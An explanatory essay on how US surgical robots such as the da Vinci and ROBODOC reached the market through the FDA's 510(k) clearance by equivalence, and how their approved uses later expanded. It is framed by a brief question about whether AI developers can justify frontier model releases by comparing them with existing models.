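# Surgical Robots, Clearance by Equivalence, and the Release of AI Models

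## What does it mean to clear a device by equivalence?

Most medical devices reach the market in the United States through 510(k) clearance, named after the section of the law under which manufacturers notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates devices. The manufacturer has to show the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally marketed, known as the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that the new device is safe and effective. Shapiro (2014), who defends the procedure in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, put its share at 98% of the devices that need review before sale.

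Surgical robots were cleared by equivalence. Their jointed arms hold a camera and instruments inside the patient while a surgeon steers them from a console. The best known is the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar decision whenever they release a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. They usually publish a system card alongside the model, which reports its test results and safeguards. Many have also published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards required at each level of capability. A developer can defend a release by testing the new model alone, or by arguing that it adds little to the risk from models already in use. How much do developers and lawmakers now rely on this comparison with existing models, and does the history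 of surgical robots give good reason to trust it?

### The 1976 law and its starting line

Until 1976 a manufacturer could generally sell a medical device without showing it to any regulator. As O'Reilly (2019) recounts in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, a government study group reported in 1970 that devices had caused 10,000 injuries over ten years, 751 of them fatal. Pacemaker failures in Florida in 1973 then led a local congressman, Paul Rogers, to press for legislation, which took effect on 28 May 1976.

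In the *Medical Device Amendments of 1976*, Congress sorted devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as adult diapers, need only "general controls", which require the maker to register with the FDA, follow good manufacturing practice and report injuries. Class II devices need more than this, and regulators know enough about them to write further rules. Those rules were at first performance standards, but since 1990 they have included a wider set of "special controls", such as patient registries and testing guidelines. Surgical mesh and surgical robots are in Class II. Class III devices sustain life, play a large part in preventing harm to health or carry a potentially unreasonable risk, and regulators know too little about them to write adequate rules.

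The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the device classes as low, moderate and high risk. Kessler and Phillips (2010), writing in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, call this kind of description an oversimplification, because a device's class also depends on how much people know about it and how much control it needs.

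The hard part was what to do with everything already on sale. Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel from 1971 to 1975, helped to rewrite the bill and later explained the problem at a workshop of the Institute of Medicine, an expert body that advised the government on health. According to the Institute of Medicine's report of that workshop (2010), Hutt went through three earlier laws that had struggled with the same thing:

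- A 1958 law gave makers of food additives three years to win approval for existing products, and Congress had to pass two more laws to extend the time.
- A 1960 law let the FDA extend the deadline for colour additives without limit, and half a century later some still had no approval.
- A 1962 law left the FDA with 8,000 applications for older drugs to review, and 20 products were still unresolved 48 years on.

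The FDA had also inventoried about 8,000 existing devices. One Senate bill would have allowed their makers up to five years to get approval. According to Hutt, this would also have given the older devices a five-year monopoly.

Congress let devices sold before 28 May 1976 stay on the market while the FDA decided on their class. A new device could also be sold if it was substantially equivalent to an older one, and it took on the older device's class and obligations. Any other new device fell automatically into Class III, and its maker had to win premarket approval or persuade the FDA to reclassify it.

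The starting date was arbitrary, and companies treated it that way. O'Reilly, a member of the industry's negotiating team, was then a junior lawyer at Procter & Gamble. Shortly before the deadline, the company's Memphis factory sent a few cases of hospital gowns and drapes to a warehouse 38 minutes away in Mississippi. Because the products had crossed a state line in time, they lawfully counted as "old" and would never need clearance.

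The FDA classified the older devices, which were the first predicates, by type, without checking whether a particular maker's mesh or forceps worked. It sorted them into generic groups, asked 16 expert panels which class each group belonged in, and issued more than 1,700 classification rules, finishing only in 1988. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reports that neither the panels nor the FDA assessed the clinical safety or effectiveness of individual devices during classification, and that the older devices in Classes I and II never went through a comprehensive evaluation afterwards.

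### The test, step by step

The 1976 law left "substantially equivalent" undefined. O'Reilly does not recall why the negotiators chose the phrase, and suspects they took it from patent law. The FDA developed its own reading over the following years, and Congress wrote that reading into the statute in 1990. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, requires a new device to have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics or, if they differ, be as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and not "raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". The FDA's guidance for reviewers and manufacturers, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), presents this definition as a flowchart.

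Reviewers start with the predicate, the older device to which the new one is compared. It can be a device from before May 1976 that does not need premarket approval, a device that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or a device that came through 510(k). The statute excludes any device that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded. A manufacturer needs only one predicate. It may cite several, but it may not combine one predicate's intended use with the technology of another that has a different use. For this step, reviewers need only documents that identify the predicate.

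Reviewers next judge the device's intended use, meaning its general purpose, from the label that the manufacturer proposes. The particular diseases and patients it is meant for are its "indications for use", and a new device can have new indications while keeping the old intended use. Whether the new indications fit within that use depends largely on how broadly the first manufacturer worded its label. For example, a scalpel labelled for cutting tissue has a very general purpose, while labelling it for removing one kind of cancerous cell makes a specific medical claim.

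A device cannot be cleared by equivalence if it has a new intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker has clearance for a device that destroys heart tissue and now wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The FDA considers this a new intended use because the treatment requires a large and complex pattern of scars, which brings new risks, and only a study of patients can show whether it works. Refusals on this ground are unusual, making up about a tenth of all findings of non-equivalence.

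Reviewers then compare the technology, including materials, design, energy source and software. The evidence is mostly descriptive, such as engineering drawings and a side-by-side table of specifications. If the technology is the same, the device is equivalent and the flowchart ends there. More often it differs, and reviewers ask whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The questions have to be the same for both devices, but the answers can still be open at this point. The FDA gives the example of a tool for dissecting embryos that switches from mechanical action to an electrical energy source such as a laser. Heat might damage the embryo. Reviewers of the mechanical tool never had to consider heat, so the new tool is not equivalent. The FDA says that it rarely refuses a device at this step either.

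If the new device raises the same questions of safety and effectiveness as the older one, the manufacturer has to answer them with performance data. The statute requires the FDA to consider the "least burdensome" way of showing equivalence, so the agency starts with the least demanding evidence. It first asks whether a description of the device is enough, which it seldom is. It then considers bench tests for things like wear, burst pressure, sterility and software faults, then animal studies and tests of how tissue reacts to the materials, and finally studies in patients. In 2014 the FDA reported that its Office of Device Evaluation asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions.

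A manufacturer whose data don't show equivalence can collect more and apply again. But a device cannot be cleared through 510(k) if it has no predicate, has a new intended use, or raises a new kind of safety question.

### One clamp, three routes

A hypothetical new surgical clamp pinches blood vessels shut with plastic jaws, while existing clamps have steel jaws.

Under 510(k), the maker of a plastic clamp names a steel clamp as the predicate. The intended use is the same. The material differs, but it raises the same questions as steel about whether the jaws slip, bruise the vessel or irritate tissue. The maker measures grip strength on a test rig, opens and closes the jaws several thousand times, checks that the clamp survives sterilisation and tests the plastic against living tissue. If the results match those for steel, the FDA clears the clamp, quite possibly before it has been used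 on a patient.

Now suppose that nobody has ever sold a clamp, and surgeons tie off vessels with thread. The first clamp has no predicate, so it falls into Class III by default, however simple it is. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to put the clamp in Class I or II instead. The request describes the clamp's risks and proposes special controls to contain them, perhaps a minimum grip strength and a warning on the label. The FDA has 120 days by statute to judge whether those controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If it grants the request, the clamp can serve as a predicate for later clamps.

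These chains of predicate devices can be long. Pai and Mordaunt (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, traced the predicates of machines that deliver nitric oxide gas to patients. All the machines on sale under one product code descended from a single device that the FDA had reviewed through its De Novo pathway and that had been recalled for design flaws.

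Suppose instead that the clamp is meant to close an artery supplying the brain, and nobody can say which controls would make this safe. The clamp then stays in Class III and needs premarket approval, the third route. Its maker has to show that this clamp is safe for this use and works as labeled. Similarity to a steel clamp no longer counts as proof. The statute calls for well-controlled investigations, including studies in patients "where appropriate", though it lets the FDA accept other valid scientific evidence. A panel of outside experts typically reviews the application.

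The FDA *clears* a 510(k) device, *grants* a De Novo request and *approves* a device through premarket approval. The routes differ in what a company has to submit, and pass rates are a poor guide to which is stricter. In 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, the FDA approved 98% of the premarket approval applications it accepted for review and found 85% of the 510(k) submissions it accepted to be equivalent.

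### A relative finding

Clearance by equivalence compares a new device with an existing one. Good bench tests might show that a plastic clamp probably injures blood vessels no more often than steel clamps do. This is useful if someone has followed patients and found that steel clamps injure vessels, say, one time in a thousand, but if nobody has measured that rate, we still don't know how safe the plastic clamp is.

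The Institute of Medicine concluded in a 2011 report that Congress had designed the 510(k) process in 1976 only to assess similarity to older devices. The FDA maintained from the outset that clearance was not a finding that a device was safe or effective, and the Supreme Court accepted this reading in 1996. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA placed more emphasis on safety and effectiveness, arguing that they underlie every comparison because reviewers rely in part on an earlier determination that both are reasonably assured for the predicate.

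That argument depends on how sound the earlier determination was. It is fairly strong for a predicate that came through De Novo, because the FDA examined that device's risks directly. It is weak for a device from before 1976, because the FDA had judged only the type of device, not the individual product. The Institute of Medicine granted that long use gives "at least a level of confidence" in the older Class II devices still on sale, but long use is better evidence about some harms than others. Surgeons will notice a clamp that slips, but they are much less likely to notice a harm that appears years later or looks like the disease they were treating.

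### Why a regulator would want such a rule

The most obvious reason for clearing devices by equivalence is workload. In 1970 a single professional in the FDA's drug bureau handled all questions about devices. By 2010, Kessler and Phillips report, the agency had issued more than 300,000 clearances. It could not have reviewed nearly that many devices through premarket approval, and the Institute of Medicine found that the staff shortage itself pushed the FDA towards finding devices equivalent.

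Manufacturers often make small changes to their devices. If each change required a new clinical trial, they would have little reason to improve a hinge or a coating, and patients would be left with the old version. Comparing the new version with the old one focuses testing on what has changed, and the FDA expects more evidence as the differences that could affect safety grow. Differences can still build up over a chain of clearances, a problem known as predicate creep. Equivalence also lowers costs and helps competition, because a second company can enter the market without repeating all of the first company's work. According to O'Reilly, the industry's negotiators wanted a faster, cheaper process with fewer constraints on innovation, and above all they wanted to avoid a copy of the slow system for approving drugs.

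O'Reilly calls substantial equivalence a "temporary bridge". The negotiators did not expect the FDA to rely on it so heavily. They assumed that the agency would soon write standards for Class II devices, and that most new products would enter the market by meeting them. But Congress never provided enough money, and the FDA largely failed to write the standards. Surgical mesh is an example. All three panels that considered it recommended performance standards, and the FDA accepted their advice. Over the next 34 years, the agency cleared 547 mesh submissions without making either standards or special controls for mesh a priority.

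## How did the first surgical robots reach the market?

The da Vinci's line of predicates starts with a robot that only held a camera. In laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts in the abdomen with long instruments, guided by a thin camera called a laparoscope. Normally an assistant holds the camera steady. Computer Motion of Goleta, California, built a robotic arm called AESOP (Automated Endoscopic System for Optimal Positioning) to take over that job, with funding and technical help from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Surgeons at the University of California San Diego tried it on patients in 1993, the first use of a "robotic assistant" in laparoscopic surgery, according to NASA's *A Third Arm for the Surgeon*.

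The "93" in AESOP's clearance number, K931783, is the year of filing. The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a discussion paper for a public workshop, dates the device to 1993, while Meadows's article for the agency, *Robots Lend a Helping Hand to Surgeons*, puts the clearance in 1994. The arm sat on the operating table, which may be why Computer Motion listed an updated version under "Operating Room Table and Accessories" in its *AESOP System 510(k) Summary* (1996). In its *AESOP System 510(k) Summary* (1997), the company listed AESOP as a laparoscope, although its basic job was still to hold a laparoscope.

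### Monarch and the endoscope rule

Intuitive Surgical's first product, the Monarch manipulator, had one arm for a camera and two for instruments with jointed wrists. The surgeon steered all three arms from a console with a screen. The company applied to the FDA on 16 December 1996, and the agency cleared the device on 31 July 1997, according to its database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (1997).

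No single older device did all this, so Intuitive claimed equivalence to "a combination" of them. The filing, republished by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics as *Intuitive Surgical Monarch Laparoscopic Manipulator*, lists AESOP, a second positioning arm called the Endex, and three simple hand tools for holding tissue back or pushing it apart. Intuitive argued that Monarch matched the positioning arms in how precisely it moved instruments and the hand tools in what it did to tissue. All its evidence came from bench tests, in which engineers measured how reliably the arms repeated a movement and how much their position depended on the direction they had come from (hysteresis), and checked whether the instruments worked adequately.

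Monarch came close to the mixing of predicates that the FDA's 2014 guidance would later forbid. Its predicates included a camera holder, which doesn't retract tissue, and a hand-held retractor, which has no motors. A reviewer could argue that all these devices served the same general purpose, minimally invasive surgery. But the FDA kept the clearance narrow. Monarch could carry a rigid endoscope (a type of surgical camera) and four blunt instrument tips listed in the clearance letter. It could not carry anything that cut, stitched or burned tissue.

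The comparison with camera holders also determined how the FDA would classify surgical robots. The FDA explained in 2015 that it had originally found the robots equivalent to laparoscope holders, so it placed them under its "endoscope and accessories" regulation, which also covers pocket battery boxes and lubricating jelly. This put the robots in Class II. Monarch would have started in Class III if the FDA had found no equivalent device.

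The FDA added that it had judged these early devices as surgical tools, by their ability to grasp, cut, dissect and retract tissue and to stop bleeding. It doesn't consider them robots, because it defines a robot as having some autonomy and these machines only follow the surgeon's hand movements.

### What Intuitive compared the da Vinci with

Intuitive presented the da Vinci as its 1997 system with more instruments. The additions included scissors, scalpels, clip appliers, needle holders and electrocautery, which uses electric current to cut tissue or seal blood vessels. The company prepared its summary in January 1999, and the FDA cleared the device on 11 July 2000 under the number K990144.

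Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instruments* includes both the summary and the FDA's letter. For the instruments, Intuitive named ordinary hand-held tools as predicates, including ones from Baxter Healthcare and Deknatel Snowden Pencer. It described the working ends of its instruments as "essentially identical in size and shape" to these tools, and said the same of their function and effect on tissue. For the rest of the machine, it named its own 1997 system as a predicate.

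The claim about the working ends is believable, since the blades of robotic scissors can look and cut much like those of hand-held ones. But the important differences are in what the da Vinci puts between the blades and the surgeon's fingers, which is motors, software and a video image. In its 2015 paper, the FDA called the lack of touch feedback the most commonly cited disadvantage of surgical robots, and it noted that even a small delay between the surgeon's movement and the instrument's can affect whether the surgeon completes a task. For this part of the machine, Intuitive relied on the Monarch clearance, which was based on a comparison with camera holders and covered only blunt tools. None of the predicates Intuitive named could cut or stitch tissue by remote control.

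In the summary, Intuitive Surgical twice identifies the 1997 system as K975001. The FDA uses K965001 in both its database and its 2015 history, and Intuitive used that number too when it listed its original submissions in a later da Vinci filing. K975001 is almost certainly a misprint, and there is no reason to suspect that a device is missing from the chain.

The FDA attached one condition to the da Vinci's clearance. It would treat any design change that affected the surgeon's ability to "personally and immediately intervene" as having a major impact on the intended use, so Intuitive would have to file a new 510(k) before moving the surgeon out of the patient's immediate vicinity. Remote surgery was a realistic prospect. In 2001, Meadows reports, surgeons in New York used another robot to remove the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, seeing the result of each command after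 an average delay of 155 milliseconds. The condition was fairly mild. A new intended use normally rules out clearance by equivalence, but the FDA asked only for another 510(k), so remote surgery could still be cleared by the same route.

### The study behind the da Vinci clearance

The da Vinci reached the American market after a clinical trial, although people often claim that surgical robots got there without one. The claim is true of Monarch. Intuitive reported in its 510(k) summary that it had run an extensive "prospectively randomized and concurrently controlled" study of the da Vinci. This means that it assigned patients at random to robotic surgery or a comparison group, and both groups had their operations over the same period. Few manufacturers have to run such a study for a 510(k).

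Bren (2000) reported in the FDA's consumer magazine that surgeons used the robot in 113 operations for gallbladder disease or gastroesophageal reflux (severe heartburn), while 132 patients had standard laparoscopic surgery. The results were comparable in safety and effectiveness, but the robotic operations took 40 to 50 minutes longer, which according to Meadows nearly doubled the operating time. In an Associated Press story carried by News On 6 (2000), Neil Ogden, the FDA engineer who oversaw the review, attributed the extra time partly to unfamiliarity and described a learning curve over each surgeon's first 20 patients. Both reports called the decision an approval, although it was a clearance. Bren also described the da Vinci as the first surgical robot to go on general sale, three years after the FDA had cleared Monarch.

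The study suited the question the bench tests had left open. Surgeons already did both operations, gallbladder removal and Nissen fundoplication, laparoscopically, so there was already a good alternative to the robot. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon frees it from the liver, clips its duct and artery, and cuts them. In a Nissen fundoplication, the usual operation for reflux, the surgeon wraps the top of the stomach around the gullet and stitches it in place. Together, the two procedures tested most of what the new instruments were for, with a surgeon operating from the console on a living patient.

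The study could not show how the robot would do in other kinds of surgery. Neither operation treats cancer, so the study did not test whether surgeons would remove a whole tumour or whether patients would live as long afterwards. It compared the robot with laparoscopy, not with open surgery. It was also too small to detect rare injuries, and since Intuitive's public summary contains no complication rates, an outside reader can't check what "comparable" meant. Even if accurate, the result gave patients no medical reason to prefer a slower operation with a machine that cost $1 million.

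The FDA cleared the da Vinci for laparoscopic procedures "such as" gallbladder removal and Nissen fundoplication, the two operations in the study, but did not limit it to them. The Associated Press reported the next day that doctors were already considering the robot for fertility, colon and prostate surgery.

Computer Motion's rival to the da Vinci was ZEUS, the robot used in the New York operation. It combined an AESOP camera arm with two instrument arms. According to Meadows, the FDA first cleared it in October 2001 for grasping, holding and moving tissue aside, but not for cutting or stitching. The company then ran two randomised trials with more than 200 patients, using the same two operations as Intuitive. The FDA cleared ZEUS for cutting and stitching on 24 September 2002. In the filing, reproduced in Innolitics' *ZEUS MicroWrist Robotic Surgical System and Accessories*, Computer Motion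 named two predicates, a standard laparoscope with hand-held instruments and the da Vinci. It reported that even in "highly selected uncomplicated" cases, trained surgeons needed at least 13 operations to approach the usual operating time. The clearance required the surgeon and patient to be in the same room.

Within about two years, one surgical robot had become a predicate for another, but the maker of the second robot, ZEUS, still had to provide evidence from patients before it could be used to cut tissue. The two companies merged in 2003, and Intuitive discontinued ZEUS.

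### ROBODOC, the robot that cut bone by itself

ROBODOC took much longer to reach American hospitals. Its maker, Integrated Surgical Systems of California, designed it for hip replacements, using technology from the University of California, Davis, and IBM. The surgeon planned the operation on a computer, using a CT scan to choose an implant and its position in the thighbone. In the operating room, the robot milled a cavity to fit the implant on its own, while the surgeon watched and could stop it.

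*Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007), a history of the device, describes early tests on 26 dogs in 1991 and ten patients in 1992, followed by a randomised trial of 140 patients at three American hospitals. After a meeting with the FDA, the robot's maker, Integrated Surgical Systems, planned to apply for premarket approval in 1998, according to its annual report (*Form 10-KSB*, 1998). A year later, it postponed the application to include a new version of the robot (*Form 10-KSB*, 1999). The original needed metal pins in the patient's thighbone to find its position, and these had to be placed in a separate operation beforehand.

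A second American trial began in December 2000 to answer questions the FDA had raised about the first. By then the company intended to file a 510(k) instead, as it explained in its *Form 10-KSB* (2007). It had enrolled only 109 of the planned 188 patients by the end of 2005. It ran out of money that year and dismissed all its staff, and it suspended its trial sites for a year because it had no product liability insurance.

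ROBODOC may have started out on the stricter route because it cut bone by itself and its maker, Integrated Surgical Systems, believed that no other available system did. NeuroMate, a brain surgery robot that the company later bought, only positioned and held the instruments, and the FDA had cleared it in May 1997. This reason is more likely than Caetano da Rosa's explanation that American law demanded extensive human studies of any new medical product, which is too broad because the FDA cleared Monarch in 1997 without any such studies.

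Germany did not require clinical trials before a device like ROBODOC received its CE mark, the European sign of conformity. TÜV Rheinland, a testing body, certified the robot in 1994, and an accident hospital in Frankfurt began using it the same year. About 10,000 people in Germany had ROBODOC operations over the next decade, almost half of them in Frankfurt. The press was enthusiastic, and the hospital said on its website that there were no complications specific to the robot.

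Opinion turned against ROBODOC in January 2003, when *Der Spiegel* published accounts from patients who felt the operation had crippled them. Within a year no German hospital was using it. In April 2004 the medical advisory service of the health insurers' associations reviewed 60 publications and judged the method experimental at best. It found no proof that ROBODOC did better than surgeons milling by hand, and it found some tendency towards more complications, including nerve damage, infections and dislocated hips.

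One patient took her case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof). Her operation in September 1995 lasted five and a half hours. The implant went in as planned, but the operation damaged a nerve and impaired movement in her leg and foot. In *Urteil VI ZR 323/04* (2006), the court rejected her claim because her doctors had warned her about nerve damage, which was the harm she suffered. But it held that doctors must tell patients plainly when a new method may carry unknown risks, and hers had not done so. Another group of German patients sued the manufacturer in California in December 2004, alleging that the robot was defective, and the court there dismissed the case in June 2005.

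The nerve injury is an example of harm that a technical measure can miss. Integrated Surgical Systems promoted ROBODOC on the fit of the implant, citing laboratory data in which more than 95% of the implant's surface touched bone, compared with an average of 20% when surgeons worked by hand. But a perfect fit does not protect the nerves and muscles around the bone. Ludwig Zichner, an orthopaedic surgeon who reoperated on several ROBODOC patients, told Caetano da Rosa that the milling had destroyed a good deal of soft tissue. One court case and one surgeon's experience of failed operations can't establish how often this happened. The insurers' review is better evidence, though it found only a tendency.

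The American trials were more reassuring. Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) reports that in both trials, patients who had the robotic operation did as well as the manual group on the Harris Hip Score, a standard rating of pain and function.

The FDA cleared ROBODOC through 510(k) on 6 August 2008 as a "stereotaxic instrument", a category for devices that use images to guide tools to a precise point in the body. The company named three predicates: a CT-guided robotic arm called Voyager, a newer NeuroMate and the da Vinci. No one had filed any of these versions when the company was planning for premarket approval in early 1998, which may explain why it changed route. The da Vinci was the least similar predicate, matching ROBODOC on only three of six features in the company's own table, because it used neither a scan nor a surgical plan made before the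 operation.

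## How did the robots' uses and designs expand after the first clearance?

In July 2000 the FDA cleared the da Vinci for laparoscopic operations "such as" the two in its clinical trial. By the end of 2009 the robot's label also covered surgery on the chest, heart, urinary tract, female reproductive organs, mouth and throat. For most of these additions, Intuitive left the machine unchanged and asked the FDA only to clear a longer label.

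### From two operations to whole specialties

The FDA issued two more clearances in the first half of 2001. The first came on 2 March, according to the database entry *K002489*, and the second, K011002, on 30 May, eight weeks after Intuitive had filed for it. The March clearance was almost certainly for chest surgery and the May one for radical prostatectomy, the removal of a cancerous prostate. The evidence is indirect, because the FDA's database entry for K011002 names no operation and lists no public summary. A report in the trade newsletter Clinica, *Intuitive's da Vinci surgical robot gains US clearance for urology market*, describes the robot as already available for general and chest surgery when the prostatectomy clearance came. In a filing of March 2002, republished as Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical da Vinci Surgical System, Model IS1000*, Intuitive listed both prostatectomy and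 chest surgery among the robot's uses, and the only clearances it cited from after July 2000 were these two.

Prostatectomy was the first cancer operation named on the label. Outsiders can't check what evidence Intuitive filed for it because there is no public summary. For the 2002 filing, the company cited a comparison of designs and some safety testing.

That label still gave examples after the words "such as", but they were gone when the FDA cleared the robot for heart surgery on 12 November 2002. The new wording covered "general laparoscopic surgical procedures", chest surgery outside the heart and its vessels, and opening the heart (cardiotomy) with the help of a camera in the chest. Intuitive now referred surgeons to the instructions for use, which set out "representative, specific procedures". The clearance's public summary, in Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instrument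 Control System & Endoscopic Instruments*, cites only a comparison of designs and laboratory tests. The summary condenses a much longer filing, so the FDA may still have seen results from heart patients.

In its *510(k) Summary* (2004), Intuitive Surgical next asked for a "labeling change / clarification" so that the robot's uses would include urologic surgery in general, which covers the kidneys and bladder as well as the prostate. The company cited only "design analysis and comparison" as evidence. The FDA cleared the change on 3 March 2005.

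Intuitive explained its reasoning most fully when it applied for clearance in gynaecology, which the FDA granted seven weeks later, on 21 April. The summary in Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical da Vinci Surgical System and Endoscopic Instruments* reports no change to the robot's design, materials or method of use. Intuitive argued that the FDA had already cleared the robot for "a full array of surgical tasks" in other specialties, and it compared those tasks with the ones in gynaecological operations. It added that its instruments matched hand-held ones already cleared for gynaecology. It cited design analysis and validation but no results from patients.

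Five days after the clearance, Intuitive Surgical (2005) announced that American surgeons could use the robot for hysterectomy (removal of the womb) and myomectomy (removal of fibroids). The company pointed out that surgeons usually did these operations through large cuts, and that patients might recover faster with the robot. That was plausible, but the company was comparing the robot with open surgery. In its summary, it had compared the robot with hand-held laparoscopic instruments, which also work through small cuts.

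Some of the early extensions did draw on experience with patients. In June 2005 the FDA cleared the robot for use in children after Intuitive reviewed field experience and published literature, according to Innolitics' *Modification to Intuitive Surgical da Vinci Surgical System and Endoscopic Instruments*. For mouth and throat surgery, cleared on 16 December 2009, Intuitive again argued that the operations involved no new tasks, but it also submitted a retrospective study from several hospitals. According to the summary published by Innolitics, the company compared the study's patients with earlier patients who had received open surgery, conventional surgery through the mouth, or chemotherapy with radiation. The summary doesn't give the number of patients. The FDA limited this use to adults and, for tumours, to the two smallest size categories, T1 and T2.

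### The general-to-specific rule

The FDA could grant these filings because its rules allow a specific use to count as part of a general use that it has already cleared. If it had considered each operation a new intended use, it would have had to refuse them. In 2015, the FDA explained how it had applied this rule to surgical robots. A manufacturer showed that its robot could perform "representative" tasks or procedures, and the FDA cleared the robot for a whole specialty. If the manufacturer later wanted to name another operation in that specialty, the FDA generally treated it as part of the cleared use. It typically expected some additional data, which could come from animals, publications or patients.

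The agency acknowledged that these general claims "have not typically assessed every procedure performed by that specialty". It also listed example operations for surgical robots in a table and noted that it had not cleared or approved many of those operations.

The rule has a sensible basis. Nobody expects a scalpel maker to run a trial for every organ a surgeon might cut, and a robot that can stitch the stomach can probably stitch the bladder. But operations that involve the same tasks can have different risks. Surgeons grasp, cut and clip tissue to remove either a gallbladder or a cancerous prostate. The prostate operation can go smoothly and still leave cancer behind or damage the nerves that control erections. Comparing tasks can't show how often that happens.

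The FDA has sometimes limited what a general use covers. In 2014 it cleared the first version of the da Vinci SP, which works through a single cut, for urology only. When it cleared a later SP filing, K230033, it required the label to say that the robot's safety and effectiveness in general laparoscopic surgery "have not been established". Intuitive would need a new 510(k) to change or remove that limit. The company has since used a 510(k) to add general chest surgery to the SP's label, according to Innolitics.

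### New machines, inherited uses

Intuitive redesigned the robot several times while its uses were multiplying, and each new model could take over uses that the FDA had cleared for an older one. For example, the FDA cleared the da Vinci S on 29 April 2005, eight days after the gynaecology clearance, and its label already included gynaecology. The S had reshaped arms, a modified patient cart with new mechanics and circuitry, and altered software. The summary in Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical da Vinci Surgical System, Model IS2000* cites design comparison, bench testing and risk analysis, but no patients. This is reasonable evidence that the new arms moved like the old ones, but it could not make up for the lack of patient data in the gynaecology filing.

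The next model, the Si, was on the market by the time Intuitive submitted its throat surgery filing in 2009. In that filing, the company named 21 of its own earlier clearances as predicates.

In 2013 Intuitive filed for clearance of the Xi, whose cart carries four arms that reach over the patient. The FDA took 277 days to review it, Innolitics reports. This time Intuitive submitted animal studies, in which surgeons used the Xi on 24 animals for operations that included removing a kidney, removing part of the colon and repairing a heart valve. Unlike tests on a rig, animal studies can show whether a redesigned robot reaches the right places and controls bleeding in living tissue, but they provide little evidence of how patients will fare months later.

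### Evidence from publications and hospital records

By 2016 Intuitive was filing much more clinical evidence than it had for gynaecology in 2005. It wanted to add a list of gynaecological operations to the Xi's instructions, all within the general use that the FDA had already cleared. According to Innolitics' *da Vinci Surgical System, Model IS4000*, Intuitive submitted 21 publications, including randomised trials, reviews and comparative studies, which covered only the riskier "umbrella" operations, such as radical hysterectomy. The FDA accepted these as enough evidence for six simpler "covered" operations, including the removal of cysts and of endometriosis, for which Intuitive supplied no clinical publications. Clearance still relied on representative procedures, but the evidence for those procedures now came from patients.

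Overall, the publications reported that patients who had robotic surgery had similar or lower rates of complications compared with other patients and went home at least as soon. Robotic operations took longer than open ones. Of the 21 publications, 16 were published by 2013, the year Intuitive filed for the Xi, so they must have been about earlier models. Intuitive could reasonably argue that the Xi did the same job, but that argument again relied on equivalence.

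The myomectomy results show how hard such studies can be to interpret. In Gargiulo (2012), 5.7% of robotic patients needed a blood transfusion, compared with 0.9% of laparoscopic patients. Intuitive noted that doctors had planned most of the robotic group's transfusions before surgery. For another study with a higher transfusion rate in the robotic group, it noted that the laparoscopic cases had been easier. Both explanations may well be right, but differences between patients can also produce results that favor the robot.

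In August 2016 the FDA cleared a similar filing, which added lung and other chest operations to the Xi's instructions. Innolitics' *da Vinci Xi Surgical System* reports 40 publications in support. Some were single-arm studies, which have no comparison group.

In 2017 Intuitive submitted its own study on the repair of inguinal hernias, in which tissue bulges through a weak spot in the groin. The results appear in Innolitics' *da Vinci Xi Surgical System*, the entry for the June 2017 clearance. Researchers collected the records of 652 patients who had robotic repairs and 602 who had open repairs at six American hospitals, and followed each patient for 30 days after surgery. Robotic repairs took 80 minutes on average, compared with 45 for open repairs. Between leaving hospital and day 30, 4.3% of patients with robotic repairs had complications, compared with 7.3% of those with open repairs.

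A new randomised trial would probably have produced two groups alike even in ways nobody recorded. In a retrospective study, surgeons and patients have already chosen the operation, possibly for good reasons. Researchers can try to correct for this with propensity matching. They estimate from each patient's records how likely they were to get the robot, then compare robotic and open-surgery patients with similar odds. This only works for traits in the records, and only if both groups include similar patients.

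A third of the robotic hernia patients had no suitable match. The robotic group still had a lower complication rate in the matched analysis, but its apparent advantage in repeat operations disappeared. One hospital accounted for 28 of the 44 late complications in the open-surgery group, so part of the robot's advantage may have come from a problem at that hospital.

Intuitive's study compared robotic repair with open repair, but the company based its claim of equivalence on a comparison with laparoscopic repair, using figures from 11 publications. The rates of complications after surgery in those publications ranged from 0 to 36%, so almost any robot's rate would have fallen within the range. One publication gave a more useful overall figure of about 8 to 9%, compared with 7% for the robot.

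The study did not assess whether the hernia came back or whether the patient had chronic pain, the outcomes that matter most to a hernia patient in the long run. The label carries a precaution that the evaluation treated the robot "as a surgical tool" and did not cover cancer outcomes or treatment of the patient's underlying condition.

The retrospective study still has some value. It included several times as many robotic patients as the trial behind the first da Vinci clearance, and it drew on ordinary hospital practice. It is fairly good evidence that robotic hernia repair doesn't cause many serious early complications, but it is weak evidence that robotic repair is better than open surgery and no evidence about whether the repair lasts.

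### The da Vinci 5 and heart surgery

The da Vinci 5, which the FDA cleared under the number K232610, can use instruments with force feedback, which give the surgeon some sense of how hard they are pressing or pulling. On 16 January 2026 the agency extended its uses to selected heart operations. Older models already had heart surgery on their labels, so the new machine was catching up. The summary released by the FDA (2026) lists nine additions:

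- repair of the mitral valve
- replacement of the mitral valve
- repair of the tricuspid valve
- freeing of an artery in the chest wall for use in bypass surgery
- closure of a patent foramen ovale, a small opening between the upper chambers
- repair of an atrial septal defect, another kind of hole between those chambers
- closure of the left atrial appendage, a pouch where clots can form
- removal of an atrial myxoma, a usually benign tumour
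- placement of pacemaker leads on the heart's surface

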